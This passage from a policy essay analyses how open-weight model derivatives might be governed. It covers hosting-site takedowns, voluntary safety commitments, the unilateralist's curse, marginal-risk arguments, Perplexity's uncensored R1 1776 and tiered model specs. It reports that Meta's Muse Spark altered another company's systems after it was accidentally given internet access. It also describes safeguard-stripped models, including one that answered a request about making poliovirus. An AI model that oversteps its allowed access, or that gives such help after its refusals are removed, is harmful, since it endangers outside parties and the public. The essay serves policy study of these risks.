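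Speech law will probably affect some rules much more than others. A ban on supplying tools for undressing real people targets a specific harm, and a court could uphold it without deciding whether model weights in general are speech. A ban on models that refuse too little would be far more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because the government would have to decide which questions a model must not answer. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so Hugging Face can remove models that Congress could not ban. The site's own policy therefore matters more in the United States than it otherwise would.

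China blocks Hugging Face and has its own large hosting site, Alibaba's ModelScope. Chinese authorities can order the country's sites to remove material, which gives them more direct power over those sites than American officials have over theirs. There is little public evidence of how they use this power against safeguard-stripped models, and they may care most about other models. A derivative that discusses the Tiananmen Square killings would break Chinese rules, while one that writes phishing messages in English might cause no trouble in China. Each government can reach the sites in its own territory, but a model banned in one country can stay available in the other.

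Copies also exist on private computers, outside all these sites. A person who downloaded a stripped model before a site removed it can keep using it, share it on a memory stick and never appear in any record. Police may find it on a seized laptop, but usually only after they suspect the owner of something else.

### Does enforcement have to reach everyone?

Enforcement can do some good even if many copies survive, because just twenty accounts received 85.8% of the downloads in Sokhansanj's data. If c is the share of downloads that a site cuts off, and s is the share of those users who find another copy, then:

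reduction in use = c × (1 − s)

If half of the affected users looked elsewhere, removing the twenty accounts would reduce use by about 43%. If nine in ten did, the reduction would be under 9%. Nobody has measured this share, and it probably differs a lot between groups. Someone who wants to undress a classmate's photo in a browser may give up if the demo disappears, or find an app that does the same thing. A professional criminal who needs a model for fraud will spend an afternoon finding or making one.

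The value of a partial reduction also depends on the kind of harm. If every use of an undressing tool hurts someone, 43% fewer uses means roughly 43% fewer victims. But when a model could help with a serious attack on a hospital or power grid, the people who persist may cause most of the damage, so a site could stop nearly everyone else without lowering the risk much. Keeping such a model away from people who have the motive but not the skill would still help, as Woodward suggests.

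Weidmann's side can reply that removals would mainly hurt legitimate users, since criminals will get the models anyway. But if stripping a model takes minutes, security researchers can do it themselves, so they lose little when a site stops offering finished copies. Hobbyists and novelists may lose more, because some of them can't or won't run the tools. A site could limit that loss by removing only stripped versions of the most capable models.

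Hugging Face could reduce harm soonest by filtering the image demos it hosts. It already forbids this use, the demos depend on its computers to run, and people who used a demo in their browsers have no downloaded copy after it closes. Makers could publish the same models elsewhere, but they would have to pay for the computing or persuade users to install the software themselves.

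## Why voluntary norms weaken as developers multiply

Voluntary norms can spread across borders more easily than laws or a hosting site's rules, because anyone can agree to follow them. Companies have agreed to several norms on AI safety, but these mostly cover a few large developers. For some kinds of harm, a norm fails if even one capable developer ignores it.

### What the norms ask, and of whom

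At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy models if they couldn't sufficiently reduce the risks. The UK government, which secured the promises together with South Korea, stressed that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had joined. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* lists Meta, Mistral and Zhipu, which all publish open-weight models, among the signatories. Alibaba and DeepSeek were not among the first 16.

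Each company that signed sets its own limit on acceptable risk. Zhipu later released GLM-5.3 with weak safeguards, and an outsider can't easily tell whether that broke the promise.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that gives providers of general-purpose models a simpler way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot aren't on the list, and Meta announced that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In Lambert and Brand's count, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models were the base for about 80% of new derivatives by February 2026,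 so most new derivatives were built on models from companies that have not signed.

The Code is for providers, so someone who modifies a model has no reason to sign it unless the change is big enough to make them a provider too, and hobbyists almost never make changes that big.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, does address people who modify models. Its *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of an April 2024 workshop with GitHub, divides 15 safety measures among original developers, modifiers, hosting services and app developers. To prevent sexual images of people who haven't consented, for example, original developers would screen their training data, modifiers would add content filters, hosts would enforce rules against models made to produce such images, and app developers would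 let users report abuse.

Modifiers mostly have a supporting role in this scheme, such as helping to test and document models. The guidance warns that some duties can be neglected when so many parties share responsibility, and suggests that policymakers may need to pay closer attention to modifiers. But the guidance is only advice, and modifiers face no penalty for ignoring it.

The newest norm is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Their companies would set up internal safety controls, have an independent auditor check them, and form a board committee to review the results. Some of the companies already take some of these steps.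 Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties or timeline. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch, but neither company signed. Even a willing hobbyist could hardly follow the accord, because he has no board and can't afford an auditor.

A separate American plan for voluntary government testing of advanced models would exempt open-weight models, according to three unnamed people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The White House finalised the plan in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

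In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) objects to a reported plan to exempt open-weight models from the government's tests. During a security test, a contractor's mistake gave Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and under the exemption it could skip the government's tests for this newer model just because it had decided to release the weights.

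### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose 20 countries could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the dangers and goes ahead, so all 20 have to live with the result. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to explain the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take an action that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them effectively decides for the rest.

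In their model, an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action does more harm than good. None of the N people who could take it knows V. Each makes an estimate, which is V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, each person has this chance of wrongly going ahead with a harmful action:

p = 1 − F(−V)

The chance that at least one of them does so is:

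P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 16% chance of acting wrongly. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. They all want the common good, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

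People who know about the curse can correct for it by acting only if their estimate is well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under similar assumptions, two people should each require an estimate of at least 0.54, and four people should each require at least 1. But this requires knowing roughly how many others could take the same action, which someone deciding whether to upload a model usually doesn't know.

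### The calculation for derivatives

Thousands of people can publish a derivative without asking anyone, and they can't take it back once others have copied it. Suppose each of N developers independently has a probability p of releasing a harmful one, whether by accident, through bad judgement or on purpose. The formula for P then gives the chance of at least one harmful release:

| Developers | Chance if p is 0.1% | Chance if p is 0.01% |
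|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on N × p, the expected number of harmful releases. If a norm cuts every developer's p to a tenth, a tenfold increase in the number of developers therefore cancels the benefit. Growth on that scale is realistic. The number of models labelled "abliterated" on Hugging Face rose about tenfold between 2024 and May 2026, although the number of people making them may have grown more slowly.

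The values of p are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. They would differ greatly between, say, a model that sometimes gives bad medical advice and one that could help someone build a weapon.

### Shared flaws and unequal skill

Real developers don't act independently, because they start from the same few original models, use the same software and copy each other's methods. Suppose a popular original model has a 0.1% chance of containing a hidden flaw that makes every derivative harmful. With 1,000 developers using it, the chance that this flaw causes at least one harmful release is only 0.1%, compared with 63% in the table, but if the flaw exists, all 1,000 releases will be harmful. The expected number of harmful releases is one in both cases. For the same average p, shared causes make it less likely that anything goes wrong, but more likely that many models go wrong together.

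Developers can also learn from each other's decisions. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* note that the simplest model of the unilateralist's curse rules this out. Someone who noticed that a hundred capable people had decided not to publish an AI model might reconsider publishing it. But people who decide not to publish rarely tell anyone, so other developers see only the releases.

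The unilateralist's curse assumes that people share a goal and misjudge how to reach it. Weidmann, whose tool removes safeguards, instead objects to the refusals themselves. The calculation still applies because it doesn't depend on why someone publishes a model, but evidence about risks is less likely to persuade someone who disagrees about values.

The risk also depends on how many developers have the skill to make a dangerous model. If only 30 of 3,000 developers could make one that gives real help with a serious attack, and each had a 0.1% chance of releasing it, the overall chance of a release would be 3%, compared with 95% if all 3,000 could. This protection shrinks as the open models that developers start from improve, because someone can strip the refusals from a capable model without having the skill to build one.

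### Harms from one model and harms from many users

For a few harms, one release may be enough. If a model could guide someone through making a biological weapon, an attacker would need only one copy, however obscure the model was. The attacker would still have to find the model, follow its instructions and succeed, so P is the chance of a dangerous release, not of a disaster. But a norm against releasing such models would work only if nearly everyone able to make one followed it.

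The harm from bad medical advice depends on how many people use each model. Suppose ten popular medical models answer 900,000 questions about doses each month, and 990 obscure ones answer another 100,000 between them. If 1% of each group's answers are dangerous, there are 10,000 dangerous answers a month. If the makers of the ten popular models then adopt a norm that halves their error rate, the total falls to 5,500, even though 99% of makers ignored the norm. Ten times as many makers wouldn't cancel this gain unless their models drew users away from the popular ones or attracted new users.

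Slanted political answers and unfair loan decisions also do harm in proportion to use, so norms among the most popular makers could help with many of the differences in ethical settings. More users probably means more phishing scams too, but one gang with one model can also send millions of messages.

### Norms attract people who already agree

Developers who would behave well anyway are the most likely to adopt a voluntary norm. Suppose 900 careful developers each have a 0.01% chance of releasing a harmful model, and 100 careless ones each have a 0.91% chance. The chance of at least one harmful release is 63%. If all the careful developers adopt a norm that eliminates their risk, the chance falls only to 60%. Persuading half of the careless developers to behave like the careful ones would instead lower it from 63% to 42%.

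Companies that sign voluntary commitments may still change little. Meta and Mistral had both signed the Seoul commitments. Özcan and colleagues point out that by July 2025, Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework, which didn't commit it to publish anything. Mistral's framework covered only the moderation of users' inputs, not tests for dangerous capabilities. Özcan and colleagues add that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release, so the unilateralist's curse applies to large companies as well as hobbyists.

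Norms among large companies can still reduce the risk from derivatives indirectly. If the developers of the main base models all filtered material about biological weapons out of their training data, thousands of derivatives would start with less of that knowledge, whatever the derivatives' makers thought of the norm. This would require agreement among perhaps a dozen companies, though the Chinese ones would have to be included. The same approach would do little to govern derivatives' ethical settings.

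### Reputation and pressure to refuse less

Trump expects reputation to make the White House accord work. He told reporters that the companies will police each other because they are themselves at stake if something goes wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Google or Anthropic could lose customers, staff and investors after a serious incident, but someone who publishes models under a made-up name can abandon the account and open another the same day.

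Some anonymous makers have a reputation to protect. A few accounts receive most of the downloads of uncensored models, and their owners may well value their followers. But followers who came for models that don't refuse requests would probably leave if a maker restored the refusals.

Makers may also compete to refuse less. Users notice at once when a model refuses something they want, while the harm from a bad answer often falls on someone else. Suppose two makers each have a role-play model with 5,000 users. One relaxes its model's refusals and gains 3,000 users from the other, who then does the same to win them back. Both end up with 5,000 users again, but with looser models than either wanted. They could agree to stay strict, but a third maker outside the agreement could then take their users.

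Some evidence suggests that models that refuse less appeal to some users. At least one maker advertises a low refusal rate, and Hugging Face switched to a more compliant model when investigating a break-in at the company. But nobody seems to have shown that competition makes derivatives refuse less over time, and easier tools could also explain the growing number of models with their refusals removed. Competition can favour caution too, since a school choosing between two tutoring models will probably prefer the stricter one.

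### When norms have held

In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the safety concerns. The pause held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Bostrom and colleagues also describe an agreement among a group of scientific journal editors in the early 2000s to screen papers for information that people could easily misuse. It had no legal force, but researchers want to publish in good journals, so a few editors could influence thousands of them.

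The Asilomar scientists could agree because their community was fairly small and they knew each other's laboratories. Many depended on government money, and from 1976 the American government required the researchers it funded to follow its own version of the guidelines.

In 2008, a norm of secrecy about a software flaw held in a small group and then broke down in a larger one. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky had found a serious flaw in the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. The makers of the affected software, including the open-source program BIND, kept the flaw secret for months and released their fixes together on 8 July. Kaminsky then asked other researchers to wait a month before speculating about the details, to give people time to install the fixes. Within two weeks, one researcher had published a good guess and a security company had accidentally confirmed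 it.

Makers of derivatives are more like the second group. A norm would have a better chance among the few people they all rely on, such as those who write fine-tuning software, run hosting sites or repackage popular models. These people are easy to find and could meet to agree on terms. But if one site rejects a model, its maker needs only one other site to accept it, so the most permissive site determines which models can be hosted. Bostrom and colleagues see the same problem with national laws, because the country most optimistic about an action is the most likely to allow it.

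They suggest that people who can't consult each other imagine a vote among everyone able to take the action, and go ahead only if a majority would approve. A hobbyist could do this alone before uploading a model, but the result depends on who gets a vote. People who have learned to strip safeguards would probably approve of publishing stripped models, but the people those models might harm could disagree.

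Deferring to the majority also has drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and that history doesn't clearly show conformity to be better. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, uses this concession to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures. They also suggest that strong pressure to conform may once have offset the curse, but has since weakened in science.

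The case for deferring to other developers is much stronger for some derivatives than for others. Perplexity didn't need their approval to remove Chinese censorship from a DeepSeek model, because anyone who disliked the result could use the original. But if a derivative might help someone start an epidemic, people who never chose to use it would bear the risk.

### Comparing a release with what is already available

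Defenders of open models argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a method in which an assessor picks a specific threat, works out how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work against it, and then estimates how much risk the models add. They found that most existing studies of misuse had not measured this added risk.

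MacCarthy gives the example of Andrew Yoon, research director of the non-profit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, which proves that it no longer refused. To estimate the marginal risk, Yoon would also need to know whether the answer was correct and whether it would help a novice more than the scientific literature, where researchers reported in 2002 that they had made the virus from scratch.

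The argument implies that, among derivatives, the first release matters most. If 100 equally capable versions of a model stripped of safeguards are already available, another one hardly changes a determined attacker's chances. Releasing a more capable original matters more, but the developer's decision is often about timing. Open models trail the best closed ones in hacking by only months, so a company that keeps a model closed may only delay access to its abilities. Even a few months could give defenders time to fix many flaws.

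Marginal risk can be misleading if the baseline keeps moving. Suppose each new release raises an attacker's chance of success by half a percentage point over the previous one. After 20 releases the chance has risen by ten points, although no single release looked important. The American export rule of January 2025 used a moving baseline. It exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open model would have exempted more closed ones. Assessors could avoid this problem by comparing every release with what was available on a fixed date.

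A release can also increase harm without adding a new ability. People with the right skills could fake nude photographs long before AI, but a free demo that does it in seconds attracts many more users and creates more victims. For harms that grow with use, the comparison has to include how easy a model is to find and run.

Some people argue that safety rules for open models are pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy replies that fine-tuning can remove a closed model's safeguards too, and that being removable is no reason to leave safeguards out. MacCarthy would ban open models that fail a safety review, and compares this to gun bans, which can reduce deaths even though some criminals keep their guns. The comparison is reasonable for harms that grow with use, but less convincing for rare catastrophic ones, because a model, unlike a gun, can be copied by its owner for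 everyone else who wants it.

Developers can also use the marginal-risk argument before any dangerous model is available, by reasoning that someone else will soon publish one similar to theirs anyway. With thousands of capable developers, that prediction may well be right. But if they all act on it, the first dangerous model will appear sooner than if each had waited for someone else to publish first.

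## Which standards would have to be shared, and which could differ

Developers would agree more easily on norms that covered only a few settings. Most of a model's ethical settings don't have to match other models' settings, and many users would be worse off if they did.

### The case for letting models differ

People disagree about religion, politics, sex, manners and how much risk an adult may take, and more research won't settle most of these disagreements. A model has to behave in some way on all of them, so somebody's view ends up in its weights. Developers commonly train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) reports that fewer than 100 paid workers typically supply those ratings. Five contractors produced half of the data in one OpenAI project, and about 20 workers produced 80% in one at Anthropic. The paper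 calls this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". When asked what a wedding looks like, the OpenAI system described mainly Western customs.

Even a company that consulted thousands of people would be choosing standards for others who never agreed to them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives this as a reason for restraint. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Governments have no better claim to set standards outside their own borders. A Brazilian clinic has no say in Chinese censorship law or in what an American company considers too explicit.

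Identical models also make identical mistakes. Suppose a pharmacist checks one model's answers about drug interactions against a second model, and each model is wrong on 2% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.04%. If the second model is a copy of the first, both are wrong on the same 2%, and the check catches none of the errors. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021 that employers who all use the same ranking algorithm can make worse hires as a group, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own method.

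This argument supports having several original models more than having many derivatives. Two derivatives of Qwen can differ on politics and sex but share the medical errors they inherited. Even models from different companies are not fully independent. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared over 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

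### What tests of R1 1776 found

Perplexity's R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 without Chinese censorship, is a good test of the case for variety. eWeek quotes Perplexity's team as saying it could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". *R1dacted* (2025), a study of R1's censorship, reports that the team identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Perplexity's Hugging Face page, *R1 1776*, describes a test on over 1,000 sensitive examples and reports that the new model matched R1 on mathematics and reasoning.

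Outside researchers confirmed that the refusals were gone from at least some copies. *R1dacted* tested R1 1776 on 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and it refused none of them. For 600 prompts, the researchers also had two OpenAI models compare R1 1776's answers with answers they had coaxed out of the original R1. One judge rated the original's answer more factual in 58% of cases, and the other did so in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The percentages measure AI judges' preferences between two answers, not accuracy, but they still suggest that retraining can make a model willing to discuss a subject without making it reliable on it.

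In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. They repeatedly prompted it to list forbidden subjects, then tested whether it would discuss each one. An 8-bit copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, including Chinese human rights and the country's political system, while the full-precision version refused none of them. Perplexity's online service had the same problem because it was running a compressed copy, and the company had fixed it by 8 April 2025. *R1dacted* also sent its prompts through that service, so its count of zero refusals depends on which copy was running.

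This is an exception to Kaya's finding that 8-bit copies behave much like their originals. Perplexity's retraining may have moved some weights so slightly that rounding undid the change. A derivative retrained to change its values may therefore need to be tested again after even light compression.

It is also hard to say what a neutral answer would be. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to R1 and several other models. R1's answers differed from the others' in all ten categories, but the answers from a copy hosted by Amazon did not. On sensitive American topics, neither version stood out. But most of the comparison models were Western, and according to the paper, Chinese models could have given a different result. Perplexity showed that an outsider can remove one government's standard from a model, but no test has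 shown that the replacement is impartial.

### One rule for every car, or a choice for each owner

Philosophers and lawyers had a similar debate about self-driving cars. If a crash is unavoidable, a car's software may have to choose between hitting a pedestrian and swerving into a wall, which endangers the passengers. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposed giving passengers a control they could set to put other people first, treat everyone equally or put themselves first. The manufacturer would have to make the car follow their choice.

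Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in the same debate that every car should have the same mandatory ethics setting, one that minimises total harm. They thought personal settings would lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. The invented numbers below illustrate this by showing the risk to two owners, A and B, where lower is better.

| | B's car protects others | B's car favours B |
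|---|---|---|
| A's car protects others | A: 2, B: 2 | A: 4, B: 1 |
| A's car favours A | A: 1, B: 4 | A: 3, B: 3 |

Choosing a car that favours her cuts A's risk from 2 to 1 if B's car protects others, and from 4 to 3 if B's car favours B. She is better off with the selfish setting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both end up with a risk of 3, although each would face only 2 if both cars protected others. An owner who switches back alone raises her own risk to 4. Someone who would never buy a car that protects others might therefore vote for a law that requires everyone to have one.

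The dilemma depends on how much the selfish setting harms others. In the table, it lowers its owner's risk by 1 and raises the other person's by 2. If it raised the other person's risk by only 0.5, two selfish owners would each have a risk of 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and a law against the setting would make both worse off by returning their risk to 2. If the setting did not harm other people at all, there would be no reason for a common rule.

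Lin (2014), in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, objects that a manufacturer can't pass its responsibility to customers just by offering them a choice of ethics settings. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have neither personal nor mandatory settings. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* favours a compromise in which the law prescribes the default and users keep some choice. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, examines a 2021 German act that requires a car to put human life above property and forbids it to weigh lives by personal characteristics such as age, but leaves many other dilemmas open.

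The comparison with language models works best when models act for people with competing interests. Suppose two people use AI agents to haggle over a second-hand bicycle, and each can choose an agent that lies. Lying helps each person whatever the other does, but if every agent lies, nobody can rely on what an agent says about the brakes, so both people could sensibly support a rule that agents must be honest.

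The comparison with cars is much weaker for a person who uses a chatbot alone, because one user's preference for blunt answers about sex or religion doesn't raise anyone else's risk. It also fails for fraud. A mandatory setting can be in each car owner's interest because every owner is in danger from other people's cars. A scammer gains from a model stripped of its safeguards and is seldom the victim, so he has no selfish reason to accept a common rule, and the case for the rule has to rest on protecting other people. Regulators can also approve a car before it goes on sale, while someone with a model's weights can create a setting that its developer never offered.

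### Sorting settings by who bears the harm

A common rule therefore has the strongest justification where a setting harms people who didn't choose it. That gives a rough way to sort ethical settings:

| Who bears the harm | Examples | What would have to be shared |
|---|---|---|
| The adult who chose the setting | Tone, religious outlook, explicit fiction, frank talk about drugs | Little beyond honesty about what the setting does |
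| An identifiable person who did not choose it | Fraud, harassment, biased loan decisions, fake nude images | A ban on the harmful conduct, though countries may differ on details |
| The public | Help with biological weapons or attacks on power grids | A limit that every capable developer observes |

Models from different developers already seem to agree more on serious crimes than on politics. Rager and colleagues compared Meta's Llama, two Llama derivatives from DeepSeek and Perplexity, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku. All four refused requests about weapons, fraud and sexual content involving minors, but they differed sharply on political subjects. Some of the agreement may arise because three of the four models are based on Llama.

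How many developers must cooperate also depends on who could be harmed. A limit on public dangers may need nearly all of them, while a rule against harming identifiable people does some good even if only the most popular developers follow it. Settings that affect only the person who chooses them need no agreement.

It is difficult to decide whether models should share a political standard. A socialist who chooses a socialist model mainly affects herself, but Kirk and colleagues warn that many such choices could divide people into groups that no longer hear each other's arguments. A single political standard for all models seems riskier, because it would give one company or government influence over everyone's answers. It would be better to let models differ and require makers to disclose any deliberate slant. Users of the original R1 hadn't chosen its silence on Tiananmen, and many would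 have learned of it only by asking about the subject.

### Medicine, companionship and security

Even if a frank answer about overdoses affects only the person who asks, that person may not have freely accepted the risk. A hospital usually chooses the model, and the patient who suffers from a bad answer had no part in the choice. A child or a person in despair may not be choosing freely either. A clinic's model and a school's model can reasonably differ on whether to state the toxic dose of paracetamol, but if they state it, both should give the right figure. Nobody's values make a wrong dose acceptable, so accuracy could be a shared standard even if models differ in how frank they are.

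Adults also choose their own companion chatbots, and many want warmth or romance from them. Kirk and colleagues list companionship among the benefits of models that adapt to individuals, but think the risks outweigh the benefits when people use these models for mental health care or emotional support. They cite reports of people falling in love with chatbots on Replika and Character.AI.

Attachment to a chatbot makes it harder to treat the user's original choice as continuing consent. Someone who chose an affectionate chatbot in January may find leaving it painful by June. A company that earns more when people stay longer has a reason to encourage that attachment. Chatbots' personalities could still vary widely, but common rules could protect children and forbid chatbots from claiming to be human or pressuring someone who wants to stop.

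Strangers bear the harm from security tools but also get much of the benefit, so requiring every model to refuse to analyse malicious software would leave some of those strangers less safe. An analyst and an attacker may type the same request, so a model's ethical settings are a poor way to tell them apart. A company that hosts a model can check who its customers are, but a developer that publishes the weights can't check who uses them. The developer therefore has to decide whether the model's abilities are safe enough for anyone to have.

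### Proposals for variation within limits

Pluralistic alignment means training models to serve people whose values differ. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three versions of it. Suppose someone asks whether an elderly parent should move into a care home. A model could set out the range of reasonable views, covering duty, independence and the strain on the family. It could instead answer from a perspective the user has picked, such as Catholic or Confucian ethics. Or it could give each answer as often as people in a particular population would, so if 70% of them favoured the care home, the model would favour it in 70% of its answers.

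The last version is useful for predicting survey results but less useful for giving advice, because the user would get one of the population's opinions more or less at random. The other two don't supply their own limits, so somebody has to decide which views count as reasonable and which perspectives a user may not pick.

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of rules to set those limits:

1. The model's provider must block content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material, written child sexual abuse material and threats of violence.
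2. The model's provider or the company running an app may add its own rules, for example that the model must give several views on whether to legalise cannabis.
3. Users choose whatever they like within those limits.

A lower tier can't override a higher one, so a user can choose a rude model but not one that gives bomb-making advice. Kirk and colleagues suggest that models could express different political views within the limits of liberal democratic values, which would exclude fascism. But their top tier depends on national law, so in China it could require the censorship that Perplexity removed from R1. The tiers specify who would apply each rule, but not which governments' rules should be in the top tier.

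OpenAI uses a similar structure in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the Spec's core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

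The layers differ in how easily people can change them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that only the Spec can give "root-level" instructions, which neither developers nor users can override. A user can override a user-level default, but only by asking explicitly. Guidelines on matters such as style are weaker still, and context can override them. In OpenAI's examples, a hard rule forbids helping someone make a bomb, while the model should generally "roast" a user who asks for it, despite a default against abuse. A further layer adds safeguards for users under 18.

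This arrangement allows a lot of variety while keeping some common limits. By default, the model should approach questions objectively, but a user can ask it to argue for one side. It should also help with a business plan for a tobacco company without asking for a moral justification. OpenAI argues that greater intelligence won't remove the need for such rules, because intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs between values are right.

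Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which leaves the model and the reader with little guidance on difficult cases. He also objects that the top level now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law. OpenAI made that change on its own authority, for every developer and user of its models. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

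### Who would set the limits, and what would hold them

For now, AI companies write most of the detailed standards themselves. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces one such document, which the company uses to train its models. Microsoft published its own in September (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers around the world now publish these documents, with little independent guidance on how to write them. OpenAI invites public comments, but its own staff approve the final text.

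Elected governments have a better claim to set limits that bind everyone, but governments disagree about speech, religion and sex. They could start with conduct that nearly all of them already forbid. China, the United States and every EU country have joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, so they could agree that a model shouldn't help someone make biological weapons without first settling whether it may discuss Tiananmen or write erotic fiction. This approach would leave out some serious harms, such as discrimination, which countries define differently.

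Agreeing on shared limits wouldn't make them enforceable once a model's weights are public. OpenAI can enforce its root-level rules on models it runs itself, but someone who downloads its open-weight model gpt-oss can retrain it to change any rule, a root-level one as easily as one about tone. Tamper-resistant training only slows this down.

Other parties would then have to enforce the limits, and which party can do so depends on the kind of harm. The seller of a companion app can enforce age limits and honesty rules, whichever model the app uses. Hosting sites and the police can act against tools that digitally undress people in photos. The original developer can filter material on biological weapons out of the training data. Filtering may not work for hacking, so the developer's main choice there is whether and when to publish the weights.

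Chinese companies apply some limits in a model's weights and others in their own services, so the same model can be censored more strictly in one place than another. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters in DeepSeek's official app that interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive topics, in addition to the refusals trained into R1. Alibaba's QwQ-32B had very little censorship in its weights. *R1dacted* reports that it clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 prompts when run outside Alibaba's website, which censored the same model much more strictly.

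A filter on a website suits a standard that applies in one country, because people elsewhere can download the model's weights and follow their own rules. It can't enforce a limit that everyone must follow, because anyone can avoid the filter by downloading the weights.
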